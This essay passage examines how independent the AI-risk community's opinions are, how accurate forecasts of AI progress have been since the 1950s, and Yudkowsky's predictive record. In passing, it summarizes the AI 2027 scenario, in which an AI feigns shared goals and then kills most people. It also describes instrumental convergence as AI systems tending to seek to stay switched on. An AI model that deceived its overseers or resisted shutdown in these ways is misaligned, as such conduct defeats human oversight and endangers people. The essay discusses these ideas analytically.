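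In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks his trusted advisers because they believe in it too. Even if each adviser reached that belief independently, their agreement should count for much less, because he chose them for it. Experts can select themselves in a similar way. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that about 70 percent of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16 percent of philosophers in general. AI risk researchers may also be self-selected, since few people would spend a career on AI risk if they thought there was none.

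To separate selection from persuasion, a researcher would have to record people's opinions when they first arrive, then follow both those who stay and those who leave. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* did part of this by asking effective altruists how their preferred causes had changed since they joined. But a survey of members mostly misses the people whom the arguments failed to persuade.

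### Bubbles and echo chambers

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed community that people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear the other side, perhaps only because their friends and favourite websites never mention it. Members of an echo chamber may hear the other side all the time, but their community has taught them to distrust anyone who disagrees. Exposure to the missing arguments is the standard remedy for a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber because its members already expected outsiders to make those arguments. One could test for a bubble by asking members to state the best opposing arguments, and for an echo chamber by checking whether they judge the same mistake more harshly in a critic than in an ally.

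The early AI-risk community doesn't look much like a bubble in its response to the famous objections. MIRI published a long reply to Cegłowski, and LessWrong taught its readers to use the outside view. But in 2022 Geoffrey Miller, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed whole fields that the community tended to ignore, including mainstream cognitive science and the history of technology. He also described a reaction he called "anti-deference". If the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that current methods could not produce human-level AI, people who didn't take him seriously might become more convinced that it was coming soon. That would be a symptom of an echo chamber, but Miller only raised the possibility and had not measured it.

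Some people complain of being shut out for the opposite reason. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced* (funnyfranco, 2025), an essay by an anonymous outsider, claims that the community welcomes pessimism only if it leaves room for hope, and rejects anyone who says that extinction is inevitable. Forum readers voted the essay down to −5, but that doesn't show whether they were closed to its view or just found it unconvincing.

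### Whom the community listens to

Better evidence comes from people inside the community who tried to trace its beliefs to their sources. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people were treating one another's estimates of when advanced AI would arrive as independent when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

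Counting the same evidence more than once differs from a cascade because it requires someone to make a mistake. Suppose one expert has evidence that doubles the odds of a claim, raising her confidence from 50 to 67 percent. Two friends with no other evidence repeat her figure. A fourth person who treats the three opinions as independent will double the odds three times and reach 8 to 1, or 89 percent, when the evidence justifies only 67 percent.

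After the essay, Clarke surveyed users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum about whose views on timelines they relied on most, and 91 answered. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical, and the question was about when AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

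The many people who named themselves may have borrowed more of their views from others than they realized. One commenter on the results, in *Did people say why they deferred to these people?*, admitted to forming even seemingly independent views largely from Cotra's and Kokotajlo's numbers. Under Clarke's essay, another commenter argued that people who hear technical reasons for a date often use them as an excuse to adopt the speaker's opinion. Clarke replied that he had done this many times himself.

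A third commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to pass a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said smart people they trusted were saying it. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and, ultimately, from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The dozen opinions all came from one person. Hassabis was right, though, and AI passed the milestone about a year later.

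Nguyen accepts the point, made by the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, that agreement can count as evidence even when people didn't reach it independently, provided they had good reasons for choosing whom to trust. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data themselves, but they are good judges of which specialists to believe. Gaensbauer's acquaintances had picked a well-informed source, but most of them could not explain his reasoning.

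### Funders, friends and spouses

Money can also make a community's opinions less independent. In a 2023 survey, 41 people who help to run and fund effective altruism rated how much their organization's priorities ended up following those of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. On a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference), the average was 4.4. Average deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences, was 2.1. Following a funder's priorities is different from adopting its beliefs, and few of these people were AI researchers. But a researcher who depends on one funder has a reason not to conclude that the funder's main concern is mistaken.

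In November 2026 Mother Jones called the people who worry about AI takeover "a small world". It quoted dire warnings from Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra, three of the five people Clarke's respondents had named most often four years earlier. Christiano and Cotra are married to each other, so their warnings are not fully independent, even though spouses can disagree.

Cotra was by then working at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic studying how much its models were speeding up its research. According to Mother Jones, one co-author of their report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and METR acknowledged that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. METR takes no money from those companies and now requires staff in that position to withdraw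 from a project. These rules reduce the pressure to please a company, but they don't stop friends from influencing each other's views.

### What company staff add

By 2026 many people who worked at AI companies shared the community's fears, but their agreement was not fully independent, because the two groups had overlapped for years. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and two university centres. Beth Barnes, who circulated the survey at OpenAI, later founded METR. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Christiano led a team at OpenAI, ran a safety nonprofit and then joined the US AI Safety Institute. By late 2026 he was on OpenAI's board. The community's funders also backed AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator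 of Skype who had long supported MIRI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

Suppose, as an invented example, that company researchers with no links to the community sound the alarm 60 percent of the time if AI is dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. Their alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3. Researchers who came from the community sound it 90 percent of the time either way, so their alarm has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence of danger. If half the researchers come from each group and a listener can't tell them apart, an alarm has a ratio of 75/55, or about 1.4. A listener who knew the speaker's history could give much more weight to the first group's alarms and disregard the second's. The most informative witnesses are people who resisted the community's arguments and were later persuaded by something they saw at work.

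Company staff see things that outsiders can't, including unreleased models and failed safety tests, so their agreement can add evidence about how AI behaves even if they learned to worry about it on LessWrong. Companies have also influenced the community. In 2018, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was the source of what the community believed, so anyone who cited the community's agreement as support for him would have been counting his opinion twice.

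### Disagreement and stated odds

The community's best defence is that its members disagree widely. Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports answers from 44 people. The median estimate was 20 percent that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been, and 30 percent that AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted would do so. Individual answers ran from about 2 to 98 percent. Another survey at around the same time, of 75 people from a somewhat different mix of organizations, found a median estimate of 10 percent for an existential catastrophe due to AI.

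Even insiders can misjudge how much they agree. Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the first risk above 10 percent, but only 11 of the 19 respondents he counted (58 percent) did. He published the figure and said it cast doubt on his original claim.

If everyone had copied one number, the answers would not have been this spread out. But they varied with where people worked. On the second question, the median was 70 percent among the few respondents from MIRI and 26 percent among those from OpenAI. Colleagues may have influenced one another, or people may have chosen employers who already shared their outlook. The survey also provides little evidence about the decision a cascade would most easily affect, which is whether to work on AI risk at all. Others can see and copy that yes-or-no decision, and everyone on Bensinger's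 list had already decided that the risk was worth working on.

The community's habit of stating probabilities helps here. In the cascade model, the third person's choice hides her doubts, but if she said "56 percent", the fourth could work out what her hint had been. A number is less useful if nobody knows what went into it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two people who both say 20 percent may therefore have separate reasons or a common source. Clarke wanted people to name their sources along with their numbers. A commenter on Bensinger's survey suggested asking for two figures, one based only on a person's own reasoning and one that also took account of everyone else's opinion. If the second set of figures varied much less than the first, the difference would show how much people were deferring.

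Members also criticize the community openly. Clarke's essay, which accused fellow members of passing on hearsay as knowledge, received 120 points on the Effective Altruism Forum. An echo chamber that punishes dissent would be unlikely to reward such an essay, although a community can welcome criticism of its reasoning habits more readily than a claim that its central worry is mistaken.

### The same tests for sceptics

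Sceptics can form cascades too. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper he is reviewing. He reasonably leans towards rejecting it, and a third referee who hears of two rejections leans further, even if the first rejection was a mistake. A computer scientist in 2010 who saw that respected colleagues ignored AI risk had a similar reason to ignore it. Thousands of researchers could have neglected the subject because a few had once dismissed it, and their neglect would then have been weaker evidence than thousands of independent judgments.

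Cegłowski's advice about the visitors in robes may suit a reader who is easily persuaded, but if that reader applies it to everyone who worries about AI, he has a reason to dismiss each of them before they speak. Nguyen says echo chambers protect themselves in the same way.

Some evidence suggests a bubble among sceptical experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning. Their opinions fell into two clusters, with AI seen either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. About 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

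Field concluded that people communicating AI safety should begin by explaining its basic concepts. But his data are equally consistent with people reading more about the subject because they are already worried. A person can also have good reasons to reject a theory without learning its vocabulary. The worried experts were themselves slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme.

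Both sides' opinions matched their professional interests. Field asked respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. People who build AI have a reason to think it safe, and people who study its dangers have a reason to think them real, although each group may have chosen work that suited what it already believed. Self-interest explains less well why industry staff were the least likely of the three groups to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The sample had only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, so these differences are at most suggestive.

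## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been since the 1950s?

Warnings about AI depend partly on forecasts of what machines will be able to do, which researchers have published since computers were new. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it out. They also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would admire. In 1968 good amateurs could still beat the best chess programs. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s, and in 1997 a machine first won a match against the human chess champion. Both took almost four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted.

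Simon went further in 1965, writing that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man could do. By 1985 the most successful commercial programs did narrow jobs, such as checking that the parts of a computer order fitted together. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as predicting a machine as clever as an average person by 1978 at the latest, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. All these dates passed without anything close to the predicted result.

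### Always twenty years away

Famous quotations can't show how well people usually predicted AI, because later writers chose many of them for being wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, instead used 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had gathered from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

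Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. But many forecasters put it between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39 percent) in that window. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A forecast of about twenty years is convenient because it makes the forecaster's work seem relevant and is unlikely to embarrass them during their career.

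Forecasters in different decades have predicted that human-level AI was twenty years away, and at most one decade's forecasters could be right. Clustering around twenty years isn't a mistake in itself, because good forecasters would all give that figure if it were correct.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI experts predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them from death, and the evidence didn't support it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

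Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever seen one of these forecasts come true. Forecasters can often judge how long a job will take if it needs only money and hard work, which Armstrong and Sotala called "grind", but they are much worse at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Many had assumed that faster computers would be enough, without showing that AI needed no new ideas.

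Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that the public dataset had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong recalculated the results by profession.

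| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now looked quite different, though the data were very sparse. People trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. Other AI researchers were about half as likely as this group to predict it in 10 to 25 years. The cluster was still present but weaker, and the data no longer supported the claim that experts forecast like everyone else.

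The original collection also contained duplicates, predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart, and survey results entered as single predictions. AI Impacts' cleaned version, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, leaves these out. In one of the surveys, from the 1970s, most of the computer scientists expected AI to take more than forty years. Researchers who think AI is a long way off have little reason to publish a date, so a collection of published dates probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

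Most of the 95 forecasts had not come due by 2012. For example, a 2010 forecast that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away meant it would arrive between 2026 and 2035. Armstrong and Sotala could show that forecasters disagreed and that some had been wrong, but not that the rest would be wrong too. They recommended much more uncertainty about any date, which is different from recommending a later one.

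### Predictions that progress would stall

Some early sceptics made fairly accurate forecasts. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and argued that success on simple problems would not carry over to harder ones. AI researchers mocked him, but progress on language and common sense was slow for decades, and funders twice cut their support. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism among its five case studies, along with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organizers had hoped for a significant advance from one summer's work.

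More recent sceptics made similar arguments about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. Gary Marcus found that neither could reliably give the correct total when one trophy was added to two on a table. In March 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. That June, Steven Pinker explained his doubts on Scott Aaronson's blog, in an exchange about whether larger models would overcome such failures.

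Later models largely stopped making these mistakes. In a public letter to Pinker in the autumn of 2026, Alexander recalled predicting this in 2022 and pointed out that GPT-4 could add two and one. He dated Pinker's first doubts about further improvement to 2019 and quoted him as saying in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". At that time, models could fail to work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. By the time of the letter, OpenAI was claiming that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

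An opponent of Marcus chose these examples, and some damage his record more than others. The trophy question tested a particular weakness that larger models overcame. Doubting that improvement will be exponential is a vaguer claim, because the same progress can look exponential or steady depending on the measure. Marcus also correctly predicted in December 2022 that GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March, would still make up facts and reason unreliably. He has been much better at predicting the next model's faults than at judging whether the approach could keep improving.

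Pinker had based his doubts on the theory that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to machines, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that AI systems that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the rest, and cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in their scores. He argued that people should assume by default that each GPT generation will beat the last, since nobody has a convincing argument for where improvement will stop.

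Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of what that assumption implies. All four steps from GPT-2 to GPT-6 were improvements, so the rule gives a 5/6, or 83 percent, chance that the next step will be too. The chance that the next three all will be, which would take the series to GPT-9, is 5/8, or 63 percent. The rule doesn't estimate how large the improvements will be or whether they will carry a model past human ability. Alexander's forecast did well in a period when companies could improve models mainly by making them bigger, which is close to what Armstrong and Sotala called grind. If further progress needs new ideas, the same extrapolation is less reliable.

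Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate in September 2026. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considered such debates a spectator sport, and said that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker persuades an audience. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家*, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. But he still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". In November Pinker (2026) began *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his answer to Alexander's letter, with a forecast that Alexander had helped to write.

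### AI 2027 and the moving dates

The forecast was *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, each generation speeds up the development of the next, and superhuman systems follow within about three years. In one of its two endings, the one Pinker quoted, an AI pretends to share human goals, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

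Pinker observed that 2027 was about six weeks away. He also reported the authors' qualification that 2027 was their single most likely year and their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come later. But many readers remembered only the title, so the choice of title was partly to blame for the confusion.

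In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It judged that measurable progress had been roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events that the scenario fits into two years would take about three. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had already moved his own estimate to around 2030. The project was grading its own work, but the scenario included enough numbers to check, and the project reported that it had predicted faster progress than occurred. Simon and Minsky made no comparable interim predictions that could be checked.

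Kokotajlo then changed direction, writing in November 2026 that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as Mother Jones reported. His group had moved its forecast five months earlier, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), and put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Frequent revisions like these may be reasonable responses to new evidence, but they make it harder to score the forecasters, who could claim credit for whichever version was closest. The fairest test would use the forecast as it stood on a date fixed in advance.

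Larger groups have changed their minds even more. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, the median forecast for the first general AI system was about fifty years away in 2020. By early 2025 it was 2031, about four decades earlier. At least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong, but we can't yet tell which because general AI hasn't arrived. The shift is also only weak evidence that forecasts will keep moving in the same direction.

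### A measurement that outsiders can't check

The AI Futures Project cited METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as its biggest new piece of evidence. In that report, staff who had examined Anthropic's internal data estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They thought most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

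The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On that estimate, Anthropic was making about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The result depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. The lower figure could mean that the index had understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

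METR also interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Taken at face value, that figure implies that models should have been improving far more than twice as fast. But people may misjudge their own productivity, or they may produce more code and experiments without making equally more progress, so the poll is poor support for any particular number.

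The strongest objection is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is more respectable than the first, but either way readers have to take METR's word for its conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed about some points.

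The conclusion may still be true despite the redactions, and someone who trusts METR can learn something from it. But commentators who move their forecasts earlier after reading the same redacted report add little evidence of their own. Mother Jones quoted a sceptic of runaway progress who said the report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

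OpenAI provided some of that evidence later in November, when it published richer data on its own models. On a measure similar to METR's main one, it found only a small increase in the rate of progress, although its employees valued AI help enough to use, in many cases, tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day. The two companies may really differ, or the measure may be too crude to show whether they do. Either way, a doubling at Anthropic may not hold for the whole field.

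The report is also a test of recent forecasts by well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz considered the measured pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*. If METR's central estimate is right, people who worried about AI underestimated the acceleration this time.

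### Errors in both directions

Simon and Minsky expected too much too soon, and so did Yudkowsky in some of his early forecasts. Marcus and Pinker expected too little of language models, as did many generalists in forecasting tournaments when they predicted benchmark scores. The whole record gives little support for adding several decades to any new date, as a sceptic who remembers only the failures of the 1960s will do, or for moving the date earlier, as someone who remembers only the failures of 2022 will do.

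A record of errors in both directions is a reason to widen the range of a forecast without moving its centre. Someone whose best guess is twenty years should give more weight to both five years and fifty. Greater uncertainty can therefore make an early arrival more probable, although people often find it reassuring.

None of these records directly tests a forecast of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI by some date can be split in two:

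P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI by then) × P(catastrophe | advanced AI by then)

Suppose a worried forecaster thinks advanced AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 10 percent. A sceptic puts these chances at 10 percent and 2 percent, for a total of 0.2 percent. If advanced AI then arrives, the worried forecaster's risk rises to 20 percent and the sceptic's to 2 percent. The ratio between their estimates falls from fifty to ten, and the remaining difference is entirely about what advanced AI would do.

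Pinker can therefore consistently admit that he underestimated language models and still reject the ending of *AI 2027*. His admission should matter more if the theory behind his underestimate also supports that rejection. He argued that intelligence is too uneven to extrapolate, and he uses the same argument against the idea of an all-powerful machine. He failed to anticipate GPT-4 using that argument, which is some reason to trust it less when he applies it to such a machine. He has a separate argument that even a very intelligent system can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments, and better scores on written tests do little to refute this.

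## How good is the record of the people who raised the alarm?

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that the most humanity could hope for was to "die with dignity". The essay contained few new arguments, but it frightened many readers who trusted his judgement. Two months later, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) advised them to trust it less. He reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier predictions and found that Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic claims with too much confidence. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other smart person who had long thought about AI risk.

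Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he considered extremely high. He also said that he had cherry-picked his examples and that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better.

### Nanotechnology by 2010

Two of the examples have plainly failed. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and was virtually certain that somebody would misuse it. He proposed building a superintelligent machine first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to create general AI as quickly as possible.

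In 2001 the institute guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It also announced a programming language, Flare, which was supposed to solve problems that no other language realistically could. In 2005 Yudkowsky was still telling potential recruits that his latest theory might allow a very small group of brilliant programmers to succeed. The institute never built such an AI, and Garfinkel could find no promising later work that built on its designs.

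Commenters objected that this material was old. One compared it to digging up somebody's high-school essays, and another thought Yudkowsky had first written the nanotechnology passage in 1996, when he was about 17. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel replied that teenagers with silly opinions about nuclear power don't usually found an organization and devote years of their lives to those opinions. He also thought the nanotechnology forecast was unusually relevant because Yudkowsky was again predicting in 2022 that a new technology would very probably kill everyone soon.

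A forecast stays on someone's record even if they later disown it, but learning from it should count in their favour. Yudkowsky has written a long series of essays about his youthful mistakes. Garfinkel thought they mostly explained why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI, and found little in them about why he had been so wrong on nanotechnology. Other commenters thought Yudkowsky had admitted his mistakes quite clearly. In a later dialogue he mocked his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human ability, and had expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

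One commenter defended the AI half of that forecast on the grounds that almost everyone else in 1999 would have given such a machine practically no chance of arriving in the 2020s. Yudkowsky has also expected too little of AI. According to a MIRI employee who joined the discussion, he predicted that computers would master the board game Go later than Carl Shulman predicted.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

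In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky described his usual scenario with a phrase he had borrowed, "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team of programmers would have some deep insights and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. This AI would need little computing power, and AI would have little effect on the world until this one suddenly took over. Hanson expected progress to be more gradual and less concentrated in one place. He also thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data.

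Hanson once asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred billion billion, in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel writes in his main text that Yudkowsky found the figure at least plausible, and gives the full answer only in a footnote, so readers who skip the footnote will think the forecast was more extreme than it was. Garfinkel is right, though, that a forecast of even ten orders of magnitude would have needed very strong arguments.

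Yudkowsky's arguments were fairly thin. He pointed out that a person's genetic code takes up less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with an operating system, and that a small change in brain design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. These facts suggest that a program for intelligence could be short. As Garfinkel noted, a short program may still need enormous computing power, and AI has since developed in roughly this way.

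Hanson's supporters have to overlook some of his own judgments about AI. He praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end. He also expected AI to need many specialized parts. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, was amazed that anyone thought the following decade had vindicated Hanson. Researchers had found that simple general programs, a few dozen lines long, could come to dominate one field after another when scaled up, which Branwen considered much closer to Yudkowsky's view.

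Another of Yudkowsky's defenders claimed that Paul Christiano also thought Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano corrected him, saying he had meant only Hanson's predictions of when AI would arrive, and that he thought Hanson had done better on how gradual progress would be and how widely it would spread. The defender accepted the correction. Hanson was right about computing power and Yudkowsky was right about simple programs, so neither won the debate outright.

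Garfinkel listed this example as disputable because a sudden leap could still happen. The prediction about the years before the leap is easier to judge. By September 2026, investors were expected to value Anthropic at about $2 trillion, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. AI has therefore greatly affected the economy without any team in a basement taking over the world.

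### Arguments treated as nearly decisive

Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at about 50 percent. Garfinkel thought the arguments available at the time had too many gaps to justify such a high number, whatever the true risk was. Most of those arguments relied on the assumption that AI would improve very suddenly, giving the first superintelligent system an opportunity to overpower everyone else. Many researchers have since come to doubt that assumption, and most researchers in one survey gave this type of catastrophe less weight than they had when they entered the field.

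A commenter replied that the arguments work almost as well if AI takes four years to overtake people as they do if it takes a week. Only a transition of decades would change much, and hardly anyone in the field expected that. In response, Garfinkel cited a 2016 list of premises by Yudkowsky, which included "rapid capability gain", and *Superintelligence*, which has two chapters on the possibility of a fast transition before it discusses what an AI might want. The historical evidence favours Garfinkel, since writers who thought speed unimportant would hardly have given it so much space. But an argument can hold without a premise that its early supporters thought essential, so this doesn't show that the worry was unfounded.

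Garfinkel made a similar complaint about coherence arguments, which use theorems about consistent choice to predict how a very capable AI would behave. Several researchers think the theorems imply little or nothing about that behaviour. After two commenters suggested a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's use of the theorems, Garfinkel said he might drop the example.

These cases can't be scored like the failed dates, because grading them requires deciding whether the arguments are sound. A commenter tried to add to the record Yudkowsky's extreme confidence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Christiano replied that nothing had happened since to show whether Yudkowsky was right, so it wasn't really part of a track record. He still thought Yudkowsky was overconfident in comparing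 the theory to the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun.

### Being first and being accurate

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, downvoted the post. He thought that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. Effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this better evidence than anything Garfinkel had listed. Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to Leó Szilárd, an earlier pioneer who was also wrong about some things.

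Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. He imagined a forecaster who said in 2020 that there was a 50 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates toward the forecaster's, though they stayed far below 50 percent. That doesn't show that the forecaster had been better calibrated than they were, because he may have been too confident too early. Garfinkel added that a pioneer may be attached to his theory, while people who accepted it later have at least shown that they can change their minds.

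One commenter took this further by supposing that Yudkowsky is biased towards expecting technological doom. He would then spend more time than others looking for dangers, and would be more likely to find a real one that everyone else had missed. Finding it would be an achievement, but only weak evidence that he lacked the bias, and so would add little support to his estimate of how likely the danger was.

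Yudkowsky's admirers also sometimes give him too much of the credit for the discovery. A commenter quoted a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Nick Bostrom replied that a machine could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. Yudkowsky had to be persuaded of this point, which later became one of the main premises of the case for AI risk.

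Ngo responded to the charge of overconfidence by keeping Yudkowsky's general outlook and adjusting his numbers. He thought a listener mostly needs to know which ideas to take seriously, and that this rarely depends on whether the speaker says 45 percent or 90. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. If that were right, preventing a deadly pandemic would help humanity survive in only one future out of 10,000, since AI would kill everyone in the rest. At 50 percent, it would help in half of them. Others in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's considered figure was nearer 95 percent, but that would still cut the value of preventing pandemics by a factor of 20, enough to change how a charity spends its money.

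Ngo and Shah were partly answering different questions. Someone deciding what to read should give a lot of credit to originality. But a donor dividing a budget needs probabilities, and Yudkowsky's record offers little reason to adopt his probabilities.

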